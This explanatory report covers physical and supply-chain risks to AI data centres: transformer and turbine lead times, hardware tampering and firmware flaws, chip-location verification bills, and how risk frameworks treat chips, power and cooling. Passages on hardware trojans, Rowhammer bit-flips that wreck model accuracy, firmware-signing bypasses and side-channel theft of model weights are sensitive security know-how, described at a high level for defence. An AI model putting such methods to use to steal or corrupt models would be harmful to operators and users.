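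Harris and Harris call the vulnerability "easily fixed". One of the former soldiers told them that simple, inexpensive additions to the site could block the least expensive versions of the attack. They visited more than two years ago, and operators may have made those changes since. But the team also found other weaknesses there, and Harris and Harris want operators to bring in people with experience of such operations while a data centre is still being designed.

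The report is also advocacy for tight security around a possible government project to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. It predicts that hostile states will treat data centres as military targets. The Gulf strikes have since borne out that prediction, and AWS's recovery has already taken longer than the security chief's minimum of six months. The strikes are weak support for the cost estimate, because they involved a state at war and damaged several buildings. A risk register can reasonably use six to twelve months as the recovery time for severe physical damage, but there is no comparable basis for estimating the probability of a cheap attack.

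### How long replacements take

Unless the owner has spares, recovery from serious damage depends on how long new equipment takes to arrive. Harris and Harris found that many critical data centre components were on back-order for several years. They cite the energy research firm Wood Mackenzie, which put the average wait for a transformer at about 120 weeks in 2024, up from around 50 in 2021. Large transformers took between 80 and 210 weeks. Manufacturers build large transformers to order for a particular voltage and size, so a spare from another site may not fit.

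Large gas turbines take longer still. S&P Global reported in 2025 that American buyers were waiting as long as seven years. Chillers usually take months, since factories make them in larger numbers. Owners can often rent cooling in the meantime, as CyrusOne's use of extra equipment in Aurora suggests.

These waits apply to ordinary customers placing new orders. The owner of a damaged site might pay for someone else's place in the queue, take equipment from a project under construction or get help from the government, which Harris and Harris think could shorten the wait considerably. A war that damaged several sites at once would make all of these options harder, because the owners would be looking for the same spares.

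Demand for the same equipment is also growing. According to a November 2026 report by Asianet Newsable, the International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* projects that data centres will double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities accounting for about three-quarters of the increase. The agency found that grid connection delays and power equipment shortages were already holding growth back, and that planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceeded what their existing grids could support.

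Harris and Harris add a political reason for delay. They believe China makes most of the world's generators, transformers and other data centre components, and in 2025 they predicted that it would quietly send more of them to its own AI projects. They admit that buyers would struggle to tell this from an ordinary shortage, which also makes the prediction hard to test.

Grid shortages can also leave data centres without backup power. Hale (2026) reports in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave* that in July 2026 the department told East Coast data centres to run on their own generators so that households could have more power for air conditioning. A site already running on its generators has no fallback, so if one fails, it may have to request power from a grid that is already short.

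In its May alert, NERC asks grid companies to test a data centre at full load and at no load before it opens, and to repeat some of the checks after a significant change to the site. An owner who replaces the main electrical equipment after a fire may therefore need the grid company's approval, as well as the manufacturer's delivery, before the GPUs can run again.

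## Can AI hardware be tampered with before or after delivery?

New AI hardware passes through many hands before anyone switches it on, and contractors keep handling it for years afterwards. Some of these people could alter a machine so that it fails, gives wrong results or leaks data. People have tampered with pagers and network equipment in this way, and researchers have found flaws in AI servers and GPUs that an intruder could use to similar effect. But there is no well-documented public case of anyone sabotaging an AI accelerator before delivery, so any estimate of the likelihood has to rely on cases involving other equipment.

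### Who can touch the hardware

| Point of access | What tampering could do | How hard it is | How easily someone could detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Put a hidden circuit in every copy of a chip | Needs an insider at the designer, or at a firm that sells it ready-made circuit blocks | Very hard, because the official design contains the change |
| Fabrication | Add a circuit or weaken a part in whole batches | Needs control of the masks and close knowledge of the layout | Hard, because someone has to image the chip and compare it with the design |
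| Packaging | Add or substitute a small chip inside the package | Needs factory access, and there is little spare room | X-rays and electrical tests may reveal it |
| Server assembly | Add a component to a board or load altered firmware | Easier, since many subcontractors take part | Possible with a trusted board to compare against |
| Shipping | The same, on servers bound for a chosen customer | Needs control of the cargo for a few hours | Possible if staff check seals, boards and firmware on arrival |
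| Installation | Leave a weak setting or an extra device | Easy for a dishonest installer | Fairly easy if someone else checks the work |
| Maintenance | Fit altered spares, change firmware or take drives | Easy for a technician with a pass | Hard, because parts change all the time |
| Shared buildings | Put a listening device nearby or reach into a rack | Depends on locks, cameras and escorts | Hard if the device sits in another tenant's space |

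Tampering early in production affects more machines, but the attacker can't choose whose. A hidden malicious circuit, called a hardware trojan, added to the masks for an Nvidia processor would be in every copy, including any in the attacker's own country. It would also be in any copy that a suspicious customer took apart, which is why Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, recommends imaging a sample of finished chips.

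Inspecting a random sample works badly against someone who alters a few servers in transit. If 10 servers in a delivery of 10,000 have been altered, opening 100 at random gives about a 10% chance of finding one. A 95% chance would require opening about 2,600.

The best-documented case of tampering in transit comes from an internal US National Security Agency document, which the journalist Glenn Greenwald published in 2014 from Edward Snowden's files. It describes staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign targets, installing surveillance implants and repacking it for delivery. The worst case at the assembly stage came to light in September 2024, when thousands of pagers carried by members of Hezbollah exploded in Lebanon. Israel had arranged for explosives to be put inside them before they were sold. The brand on the pagers belonged to a Taiwanese company, which said it had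 licensed its name to a firm in Budapest.

After delivery, people with a legitimate reason to be in the data centre have the easiest access to the hardware. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) discusses colocation, in which several companies rent racks in one building. More than 90% of public data centres are colocation facilities, though they hold only about a fifth of the world's computing capacity. Short-term contractors swap servers constantly, and Shah and Feldman think a technician or neighbouring tenant could easily plant a device or fit an altered part. Landlords rarely advertise who else is in the building, and with vacancies near zero, tenants take what space they can get.

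Shah and Feldman describe no case in which a tenant did this. The largest AI companies tend to fill whole halls or buildings, so neighbouring tenants are probably a greater danger to smaller customers, though contractors are a danger to customers of any size.

### Flaws in servers and GPUs already on sale

The strongest evidence concerns products that data centres already use. A server's management controller, or BMC, can restart the machine and reinstall its software. In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw in BMC firmware from AMI, an American company that supplies many server brands. The flaw, which had the maximum severity score of 10, let anyone who could reach the BMC over a network get past the login, then install malware or leave the server unable to start. That June the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, added it to its list of flaws that attackers have used. It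 was the first BMC flaw on the list.

Because AMI sells to competing server makers, a customer who bought from two brands as a precaution could have had the same flaw in both. The flaw is therefore a possible source of common-cause failure, like the refrigerator controllers in the French supermarkets.

Server makers sign their firmware so that machines will reject altered versions. In September 2025 Binarly, another security company, disclosed two ways around this check on Supermicro servers. One defeated Supermicro's January fix for a flaw that Nvidia researchers had found. An attacker first needs administrator access to the BMC, which limits who can use these methods. But altered firmware stays in place when the owner reinstalls the operating system, so an intruder who got in once could keep control for a long time.

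*AI's hidden attack surface* (Osborne, 2026) describes University of Toronto research in which flipping a single bit in GPU memory cut a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. The researchers exploited Rowhammer, a known problem in dense memory where heavy use of some cells can disturb their neighbours. Nvidia advised customers to turn on error correction, which repairs single flipped bits, so Osborne's claim that no software patch can fix the flaw is too strong. The researchers say error correction slows some AI work by up to 10% and uses about 6% of the memory. They tested a workstation card with ordinary graphics memory, not the HBM used in data centre accelerators, and the attacker had to be running a program on the same GPU as the victim.

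Osborne lists counterfeit chips as another danger. Counterfeiters mostly want money, so a fake is usually an old or inferior part with a new label, and it is more likely to malfunction than to be used for spying. In 2024 an American court sentenced Onur Aksoy to six and a half years in prison for selling counterfeit Cisco network equipment from China and Hong Kong, some of which reached hospitals and military systems. Much of it was older equipment altered to look new, and it often malfunctioned. Shortages help counterfeiters because buyers whose usual supplier has sold out may turn to an unvetted one.

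### Reports that nobody has confirmed

The most famous claim of hardware tampering is probably wrong, or at least much overstated. In October 2018 *Bloomberg Businessweek* reported that Chinese operatives had got subcontractors to add chips not much bigger than a grain of rice to Supermicro server boards. The magazine cited 17 unnamed people and said the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Apple and Amazon.

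Apple, Amazon and Supermicro all denied Bloomberg's report in detail. The US Department of Homeland Security and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said they had no reason to doubt the companies. An investigations firm hired by Supermicro tested boards and found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting and published a longer account in 2021, with some former officials as named sources. Nobody has publicly produced an altered board in eight years, even though the story gave every large server owner a reason to look for one.

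The second report concerns inverters, the devices that connect solar panels and batteries to the grid. Reuters reported in May 2025 that American specialists taking apart Chinese-made inverters had found communication devices, including cellular radios, that the product documents did not list. The specialists had also found undocumented communication devices in batteries. Reuters cited two unnamed people, who did not identify the manufacturers or say how many units the specialists had examined. China's embassy in Washington objected to what it called a smear.

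An undocumented radio is more plausible than a rice-sized spy chip, but its purpose is less clear. It could be meant to bypass a firewall, or it could be a maintenance feature or leftover part that nobody documented. This matters to AI sites because many operators are adding batteries, which could contain such radios, to smooth the power swings of training runs. Buyers can ask what the part is and whether the equipment will work without it before they know why it is there.

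### What only laboratories have shown

In 2016 researchers at the University of Michigan built a processor with a hardware trojan about the size of a single logic gate, among hundreds of thousands of others. The trojan gave extra powers to any program that triggered it, and ordinary testing did not trigger it. This proved that a factory could hide such a circuit in a working chip, though it was not evidence that any factory had done so.

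Inspectors can detect tampering in a chip if they have enough information about its design. Puschner and colleagues (2023) photographed four chips under an electron microscope and compared the images with design files in which they had made 40 small changes to simulate tampering. They found 37 of the changes. All three misses were on the 28-nanometre chip, the most advanced of the four, and AI processors have much finer features. The method also requires the design files, so a designer such as Nvidia could use it to check the factory that makes its chips, but customers, who don't have the files, could not use it to check the designer.

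Other experiments involve stealing a model rather than corrupting it. Smith and Ingram cite work from 2021 in which a person with physical access to a GPU recovered a complete neural network by reading the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the server. Nvidia's newer data centre chips can encrypt that traffic, which helps, but the attacks in *TEE Anchor* extracted secrets from encrypted memory.

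### The attacks IAPS considers neglected

IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, by Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, draws on interviews with and input from 21 experts in cyber and hardware security. They give priority to attacks that are peculiar to AI hardware, that need the skills of a state, and for which the responsibility for defence falls between several vendors. They list these as neglected:

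- Side-channel attacks, in which someone infers secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions.
- Supply chain attacks on hardware, which include tampering with cables, cooling and power equipment before installation.
- Theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, through the main network, the management network or a hidden channel.

Model weights are hard to steal quietly because they are so large, but a small leak can be part of a larger theft. A side channel that leaked 1,000 bits a second would need about 250 years to copy a one-terabyte model, which is 8 trillion bits, but only about a quarter of a second to copy a 256-bit encryption key. With the key and a hidden connection running at 100 megabits a second, the thief could copy the model in about 22 hours, though somebody watching the outgoing traffic might notice. These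 speeds are only illustrative.

IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is "likely poorly defended" against side channels, and that outsiders struggle to study it because the designs are secret. The public record is also thin because most AI companies do not have to report security incidents. OpenAI, for example, chose not to tell the authorities about a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker was acting alone. The lack of known cases is therefore less reassuring than it would be in aviation, where airlines have to report accidents.

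IAPS's most contentious claim is that components made in China are especially risky, though it accepts that products from elsewhere may also be vulnerable. It sees the Chinese components as both a route for tampering and a chokepoint that an adversary could exploit, and wants governments to identify them and buy them elsewhere.

The chokepoint risk is easier to support than the tampering risk, since China has already cut off gallium. As evidence of the tampering risk, IAPS cites Chinese state hackers who got into critical American networks and stayed hidden for months or years. This is good evidence of skill and patience, but breaking into networks is different from altering products in a factory. The concern applies most to power and cooling equipment, since leading accelerators and their memory come mainly from outside China.

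The American government came close to acting on this. According to Shah and Feldman, the Commerce Department drafted limits on selling Chinese equipment for US data centres, but the Trump administration shelved them in early 2026 to avoid antagonising Beijing after the dispute over rare earths, whose supply China controls.

### When the paperwork is false

Buyers and regulators rely on custody records, which show who held a product at each step, but these records can be falsified. In a Texas case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports, according to The Cipher Brief. Between October 2024 and May 2025 they exported or tried to export at least $160 million of Nvidia H100 and H200 GPUs. The scheme relied on falsified shipping records and shell transactions, and more than $50 million came by wire transfer from China.

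Nobody accused Hsu of altering the chips. But if false papers can hide where a shipment went, they can also hide a stop on the way or the history of a GPU resold as new. Organisations that buy through brokers should check the hardware as well as the documents.

Inspections can also fail, if one disputed report is right. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that smugglers had set up "phantom" data centres in Southeast Asia, waited for inspectors to approve them, then taken the servers apart and carried them into China for the AI company DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen nothing to substantiate this.

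### The dispute over controls built into chips

Because of smuggling, American lawmakers want chips whose location can be verified. One method is to time a chip's reply to a message from a computer at a known location. The chip signs its reply with a secret key so that no other machine can answer for it. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply but can't speed it up, so a chip in Shanghai can't appear to be in Kuala Lumpur.

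Real networks add delays that make the location estimate less precise. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in its H20 chips. Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025) linked the summons to American calls for tracking features. According to Tang's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops* (2025), the regulator cited unnamed American AI experts for its claim that Nvidia had mature technology to locate chips and disable them remotely. Nvidia denied having any backdoor that would let someone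 control its chips remotely. Neither side's word settles the matter, because China had reasons to favour its own chipmakers, Nvidia had sales to protect, and a customer without the design files can't rule out a hidden function.

Nvidia argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a remote off-switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 American encryption chip with built-in government access, in which researchers soon found serious flaws. Nvidia accepts optional monitoring software that the customer controls.

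This argument is strong against an off-switch but weaker against a location check. The Chip Security Act, which Representatives Bill Huizenga and Bill Foster introduced in May 2025, is about location. An earlier draft from the House Rules Committee would have accepted periodic on-site audits, certification by an American company or location checks by ping, and the first two need no change to the chip. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* found that the draft it examined avoided mandatory kill switches and told the Commerce Department not to require anything that created exploitable flaws. Any tracking software still gives attackers another target, because it runs on the customer's servers and records where valuable hardware is.

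People also disagree about whether tracking works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports Foster's claim that Nvidia's representatives told him privately, but never in writing, that they could do it. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, points to working prototypes on H100s and complains that the industry wants proof at global scale before it will allow the deployment that could provide that proof.

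On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out GPUs to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying where its products are. The tool monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about half a percent of the 20 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted by late 2025. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites.

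The bill is close to becoming law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in March (Asianet Newsable, *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose approval it needed to go into the annual defence bill, along with two bills that would tighten sales of chips and chipmaking tools to China. Eastland notes in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that Congress has passed the defence bill every year for half a century. A June amendment text from the House Rules Committee (2026) would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require the checks.

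Supporters of tighter control may go further. Before introducing the bill, Foster told Reuters that unlicensed chips should not be able to start up, and now plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs. Petrie's design is one way this might work. Each accelerator would contain thousands of small circuits that together take up about 0.5% of the chip. Each circuit would block an essential operation unless it had recently received a valid licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the circuits without breaking the chip.

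Petrie also warns that if someone destroyed every copy of the keys that generate licences, the chips would stop working permanently. A cut in communications would stop them once their current licences ran out, so Petrie suggests making each licence last for days and planning to send new ones by satellite or by hand. Installed chips can keep working after production halts, but under a licensing scheme they would all depend on the body that issues the licences, which would be a new chokepoint.

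## What do risk frameworks say about chips, power and cooling?

Most official guidance on AI hardware is about protecting it from attackers. The best-known AI risk frameworks contain very little guidance on what an organisation should do if chips stop arriving or a data centre loses power or cooling. General guidance on supply chains and resilience covers these events better, though little of it was written with AI in mind. European law goes furthest, because it requires banks and data centre companies to document some of these risks.

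It is worth checking whether each text names hardware, covers loss of supply, covers power or cooling, and calls for a risk to be recorded.

### NIST's AI risk framework

The usual starting point in the United States is NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), voluntary guidance for any organisation that builds or uses AI. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023), the part that organisations work through, has four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), each divided into numbered outcomes. Three groups of outcomes concern suppliers:

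- Govern 6 asks for policies on "third-party software and data and other supply chain issues".
- Map 4 asks organisations to map risks for every component, "including third-party software and data".
- Manage 3 asks them to monitor "third-party resources" regularly and to document their controls.

A chip shortage could count as one of the "other supply chain issues", and rented GPUs are a third-party resource. But the core mentions hardware only once, in its introduction to the govern function. Govern 6.2, the outcome on contingency plans, covers failures in "third-party data or AI systems deemed to be high-risk". A law firm could use it to plan for an outage at its chatbot supplier, but the wording does not clearly cover a company waiting for a delayed order of GPUs. The core does not mention cooling or electricity, though one outcome covers the environmental impact of training models.

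NIST asks organisations to document the likelihood and size of each impact, choose a response (mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting the risk) and document the risk that remains. Several of the main columns of a risk register hold this information. But the remaining risks that NIST wants documented are those to people who acquire or use the AI system. NIST built its framework around harm that AI does to people, whereas a physical chokepoint first harms the AI system, and harms people only when a service they rely on stops.

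NIST is revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. Those instructions don't affect the supplier outcomes, but NIST might remove the environmental outcome.

A companion document with the same main title, NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), adapts the framework to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or code. This generative AI profile covers 12 risks, including "value chain and component integration", where the components are mainly datasets, pre-trained models and software libraries.

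The profile's suggested actions, which the compliance site myctrl.tools lists by number, come closer to addressing chokepoints. One is to look for over-reliance on third-party data and identify fallbacks. Another is to test those fallbacks, which may include doing the work by hand. An action under Manage 3.1 includes testing for hardware vulnerabilities, among other things. An organisation could adapt these actions to chips by reading "computing capacity" for "data", but the profile doesn't suggest this.

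### The draft for AI data centres

In July 2026 NIST published a first draft of guidance specifically for AI data centres, numbered SP 800-239. In it, Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, start from NIST's earlier work on supercomputers and look for what is different about AI. They divide a data centre into four zones:

- an access zone, where users and administrators connect
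- a management zone, where staff configure and monitor the machines
- a computing zone, which contains the accelerators
- a storage zone, for data and models

The zones deliberately exclude chillers, transformers and loading bays. Guo and Tomlinson write that complete security must also include the site perimeter, the building, the control systems for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, but that these are "beyond the scope of this document". They promise a "correlative initiative" to cover them but give no date. Because they use "AI data center" to mean only the computing environment, a reader who goes straight to the list of threats could mistake it for a complete one.

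That list still includes some physical matters. Guo and Tomlinson warn that states and other attackers may plant backdoors in servers and accelerators or sabotage them. They blame the demand for AI hardware for a "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured supply chain". Concentration here is a security weakness because an attacker needs to get into fewer places. They do not discuss what happens to a data centre when one of the few suppliers stops delivering.

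They treat power and cooling similarly, noting that an attack on the control systems can deny service to users but that a separate effort covers that subject. They also list "malicious power/thermal attacks" among the dangers of sharing a building or a cluster with other customers, without saying more.

Risk frameworks give firmware much more space than chips, power and cooling, and rank threats to its integrity among the most significant that AI data centres face. They warn that a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) can be a route into the rest of the machine, which fits the AMI flaw of 2025.

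One threat that needs no attacker is silent data corruption, which happens when a processor miscalculates and reports no error. Guo and Tomlinson say many defective chips are getting past manufacturers' tests, and that the results can include corrupted training data and wrong answers from a model. Operators can screen their hardware, add checks in software and keep redundant copies of data. These checks would also catch some sabotage, since a chip that miscalculates by accident looks much like one that somebody has altered.

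The draft also covers training one model across several data centres, which gets around the limits on power and cooling at any one site. This can keep some work going when one site fails, but it depends on long-distance network links, which give attackers another place to intercept traffic.

Guo and Tomlinson's recommendations fall into six areas, and the one on fault tolerance is the most useful against disruption. In very large clusters, hardware fails "daily, sometimes hourly", and one failed machine can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. They recommend spare hardware, active monitoring, and checkpoints, which are saved copies of a half-trained model from which the run can resume. If a machine fails partway through a step, the others can redo just the lost calculations. These measures work well when a few machines out of thousands fail. If a whole hall loses its cooling,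 the operator needs access to accelerators elsewhere to resume from a checkpoint, and the draft has no advice on securing them.

The other recommendations cover access, monitoring, zero trust (checking every request, even from inside the network), human approval of important actions, and building in security from the start. Guo and Tomlinson ask for extensive logging but do not ask for risks to be recorded. They use the word "chokepoint" for the software gateway that receives requests to a model, which they want to keep because it is a good place for defenders to inspect traffic. The draft does not use the word in its supply chain sense.

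The NIST draft is voluntary, but Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, a legal commentary, notes that it could end up in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have. It also notes that the draft puts more of the work on operators than on their customers.

NIST's planned guidance on AI incidents might fill the gap. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, it will extend to supporting infrastructure and the AI supply chain. NIST is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse and malfunction. A burst coolant pipe might count as a malfunction, but a cancelled delivery would be hard to place in either part. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) proposes a separate NIST profile called *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure*, which is less relevant because it covers AI that helps to run power grids and factories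 rather than the power and factories that AI needs. Only one of its eight examples involves data centres, and there AI is the tool that keeps them running in an emergency.

### Guidance built around attackers

The joint guidance that eight security agencies updated in March 2026 is probably the most widely endorsed advice on the AI supply chain. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) first published it, and agencies from Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States have since joined. Its section on infrastructure and hardware is only a few paragraphs long. The agencies judge that most hardware risks "mirror those found in conventional cyber systems", but that accelerators add new ones through their drivers and firmware. They recommend signed drivers and firmware, verified start-up, logging, and separate management networks with their own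 passwords and audits.

This is good advice against tampering. A separate management network, for instance, would have kept most intruders away from the vulnerable AMI controllers. But the agencies do not address supply interruptions directly. The closest they come is suggesting, in the section on outside services, that contracts might set "continuity requirements". They also recommend listing suppliers, manufacturers, distributors and subcontractors, which could help an organisation find a chokepoint, although they give cyber security as the purpose. The Australian agency's summary of the March changes lists new material on risk management, data and model testing, but none on hardware.

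The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group whose founders include Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, has more direct knowledge of the hardware business. But its *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain* (2025) comes from its working group on software and treats infrastructure mainly as a possible way in for attackers. The paper's list of threats to infrastructure during model development includes unclear provenance, compromised serving systems, backdoors from development tools, tampering with training, and compromised software dependencies, but not a shortage of chips.

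The group's advice that customers ask a provider which cloud companies it relies on is still useful here. The group warns that customers cannot assess their risk accurately without documents showing this. A buyer who asked two chatbot suppliers might find that both rent from the same cloud region.

MITRE ATLAS is a public catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. Its entry on AI supply chain compromise has a subheading for hardware, which includes disrupting the supply as well as manipulating it. ATLAS is one of the few AI-specific texts that mention loss of hardware, but it covers only losses caused by attackers, not those caused by events such as earthquakes. MITRE's *SAFEAI Full Report*, which combines ATLAS with NIST's standards, focuses its discussion of the supply chain mostly on software libraries and pre-trained models.

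The MIT AI Risk Repository collects more than a thousand risks from dozens of published frameworks and sorts them into seven domains, such as misinformation, privacy and security, and AI system failures. It is probably the best place to check whether anyone has listed hardware dependence as an AI risk. The repository covers hardware under security, as a source of vulnerabilities, electricity under environmental harm, and industry concentration under power and inequality. No subdomain covers AI systems that stop working because they lose their chips, power or cooling. Since the repository is compiled from other people's work, this is fair evidence that writers on AI risk have rarely treated hardware dependence as a risk.

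### General standards reach further

ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, is the only one of the AI-specific texts that auditors can certify an organisation against. One of its controls asks the organisation to document the computing resources its AI uses. The accompanying advice suggests recording whether they are on the premises or in a cloud, what processing, storage and networking they include, and the hardware's cost and environmental impact.

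A cloud customer who had kept such a record for AI running in Bahrain would have known at once what to move in March 2026. But the control produces an inventory, which does not show what would happen if something on it became unavailable. The standard also requires a documented assessment of AI risks, and one of its annexes lists hardware problems as a possible source, giving defective components and trouble moving a model between systems as examples. In a table that matches the two documents, NIST pairs its outcome on contingency plans with the ISO items on suppliers and responsibilities, but not the one on computing resources.

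NIST's general guide to supply chain risk, SP 800-161, covers all kinds of technology, including hardware, and counts supply disruption, service outages and natural disasters as threats alongside malware and counterfeits. It also calls for documented supply chain risk assessments. The guide builds on NIST's control catalogue, SP 800-53, which includes a control called "adequate supply". Organisations can meet it by using several suppliers, stockpiling spares or finding substitute parts. The catalogue also has controls for emergency power, fire, temperature and humidity.

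These documents long predate the current shortage, and some of their advice is hard to apply to AI hardware. An organisation cannot buy EUV machines from several suppliers, and keeping spare accelerators is expensive when each costs tens of thousands of dollars and a better model comes out every year or two. The documents can still help an organisation think through its supply risks.

NIST's *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Megas, Cuthill et al., 2025) has a place for hardware supply, power and cooling because it arranges its advice under the outcomes of NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Those outcomes include keeping inventories of hardware, recording the risks that each supplier poses, maintaining enough capacity to keep services available and protecting equipment from environmental threats such as excessive heat. The profile covers securing AI systems,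 using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. It was still a preliminary draft in December 2025, and its practical value will depend on how much AI-specific advice the final version gives under those outcomes.

### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act mentions hardware several times, mostly to help regulators understand a system. Companies that sell high-risk AI, such as software for screening job applicants, must describe the hardware it is meant to run on. They must also maintain a documented process for managing risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and make the system robust, possibly with backups. These requirements do not oblige them to consider whether they will still be able to get chips.

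Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have one duty that covers physical facilities, which is to protect the model and its "physical infrastructure" with adequate cybersecurity. Developers can sign the accompanying code of practice to show that they comply. Its security measures are mostly meant to prevent the theft of models. Signatories commit to assessing and documenting four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. A developer could therefore comply fully with the code while depending on a single data centre with no spare transformer.

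The Act addresses the risks AI poses to data centres more clearly than the risks to AI systems of losing a data centre. It classifies AI used as a safety component in critical digital infrastructure as high-risk, and its recitals give fire alarm controls in cloud computing centres as an example.

DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act for banks, insurers and other financial companies, comes much closer to what a chokepoint entry needs. It has applied since January 2025, and it was not written for AI, but an AI service that a bank buys is a technology service like any other. The main duties run in this order:

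1. Before signing a contract for a service that supports an important function, the company must consider whether the supplier is "not easily substitutable", and whether it already depends on that supplier, or on closely connected ones, for other important functions.
2. It must keep a register of all its contracts for technology services.
3. For services behind important functions, the official templates ask how hard the supplier would be to replace, whether there is an exit plan, what stopping the service would do, and whether the company has identified an alternative.
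4. The templates also ask for the subcontractors that underpin those services, ranked by their distance from the company.

Suppose a bank uses an AI model to detect fraud, and the model's supplier rents GPUs from AWS. DORA's register would list the supplier at rank 1 and AWS at rank 2. If the bank's payment system also runs on AWS, the register would show that both systems depend on it. The register lists contracts rather than risks, so the bank still has to record this shared dependence as a risk with a likelihood and an owner. TSMC would not appear because the register covers only technology services to the bank, and making a chip for somebody else's supplier is not one.

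Supervisors collect and combine these registers, so they can spot a shared dependence on one cloud even when ten departments each record it as modest. In November 2025 the EU's financial authorities used them to name 19 critical suppliers, which they now oversee directly. The list includes the European cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and the data centre companies Equinix and InterXion.

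DORA's more detailed rules also require recovery plans to consider scenarios including data centre failure, physical attacks, political instability in a supplier's country and widespread power cuts. Anyone who had planned for all four would have been fairly well prepared for the Gulf strikes.

American bank supervisors are less prescriptive. The OCC (2026), which supervises national banks, has a framework for examining how banks use AI, with sections on suppliers and operational resilience. The framework calls AI "super intelligence" because of an executive order of 29 September 2026. NIST is adopting the same term, so in recent American documents "super intelligence" can mean an ordinary credit-scoring model.

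### Are data centres critical infrastructure?

Governments use the label "critical infrastructure" for services whose loss would seriously harm a country. The consequences of the label vary by country.

A 2024 US presidential memorandum lists 16 critical sectors. Data centres are not a sector of their own, but most come under information technology or communications, and an individual site can be critical if its loss would be serious enough. Critical status brings government support and information more than duties. NERC is now writing enforceable rules for large data centres, but these are meant to protect the grid from the data centres, so an operator that meets every standard may still have poor backup power.

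The United Kingdom made data centres critical national infrastructure in September 2024, alongside energy and water. The designation promised them more government help in an emergency but did not by itself create legal duties. A bill from November 2025 proposed such duties for data centres of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company runs the site only for its own use.

In the EU, cloud and data centre providers belong to the "digital infrastructure" sector under NIS2, the general cybersecurity directive. NIS2 takes an "all-hazards" approach, so it also covers the physical environment of computer systems. A 2024 regulation sets out the detailed requirements for these companies, and it comes closest of all these texts to covering the whole subject. Companies must identify and document risks to availability, including single points of failure. They must protect their facilities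 against failures of electricity, water, ventilation and air conditioning, and consider redundant supplies and emergency fuel contracts. When choosing suppliers, they must consider their own ability to diversify, and they must keep a register of their direct suppliers.

NIS2's definition of a data centre service excludes sites that a company runs only for its own purposes. A developer that trained its models in its own building and sold no computing capacity could therefore fall outside the directive's data centre rules, although NIS2 might cover it for another reason. The British bill would cover nearly any such site used for serious AI training, because its threshold is 10 megawatts.

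### How the texts compare

| Text | Names hardware? | Loss of supply? | Power or cooling? | Asks for a recorded risk? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI framework | Once, in the core | Only as "other supply chain issues" | No, only environmental impact | Yes, mainly for harm to people |
| Generative AI profile | Yes, as vulnerabilities | Fallbacks, mainly for data and AI services | No, only environmental impact | Yes, for value chain risks |
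| Draft Cyber AI Profile | Yes, through the general framework | Through supplier and capacity outcomes | Through environmental threats | Yes, through the general framework |
| Draft SP 800-239 | Yes | No | As a threat, then out of scope | No |
| SP 800-161 | Yes | Yes | In its companion catalogue | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Yes | No | No, only environmental impact | Yes, but not for supply in particular |
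| MITRE ATLAS | Yes | Only when an attacker causes it | No | No |
| Coalition for Secure AI | As computing resources | Not among its infrastructure threats | Not among its infrastructure threats | No |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes, as vulnerabilities | No category for it | No, only environmental harm | No, it is a catalogue |
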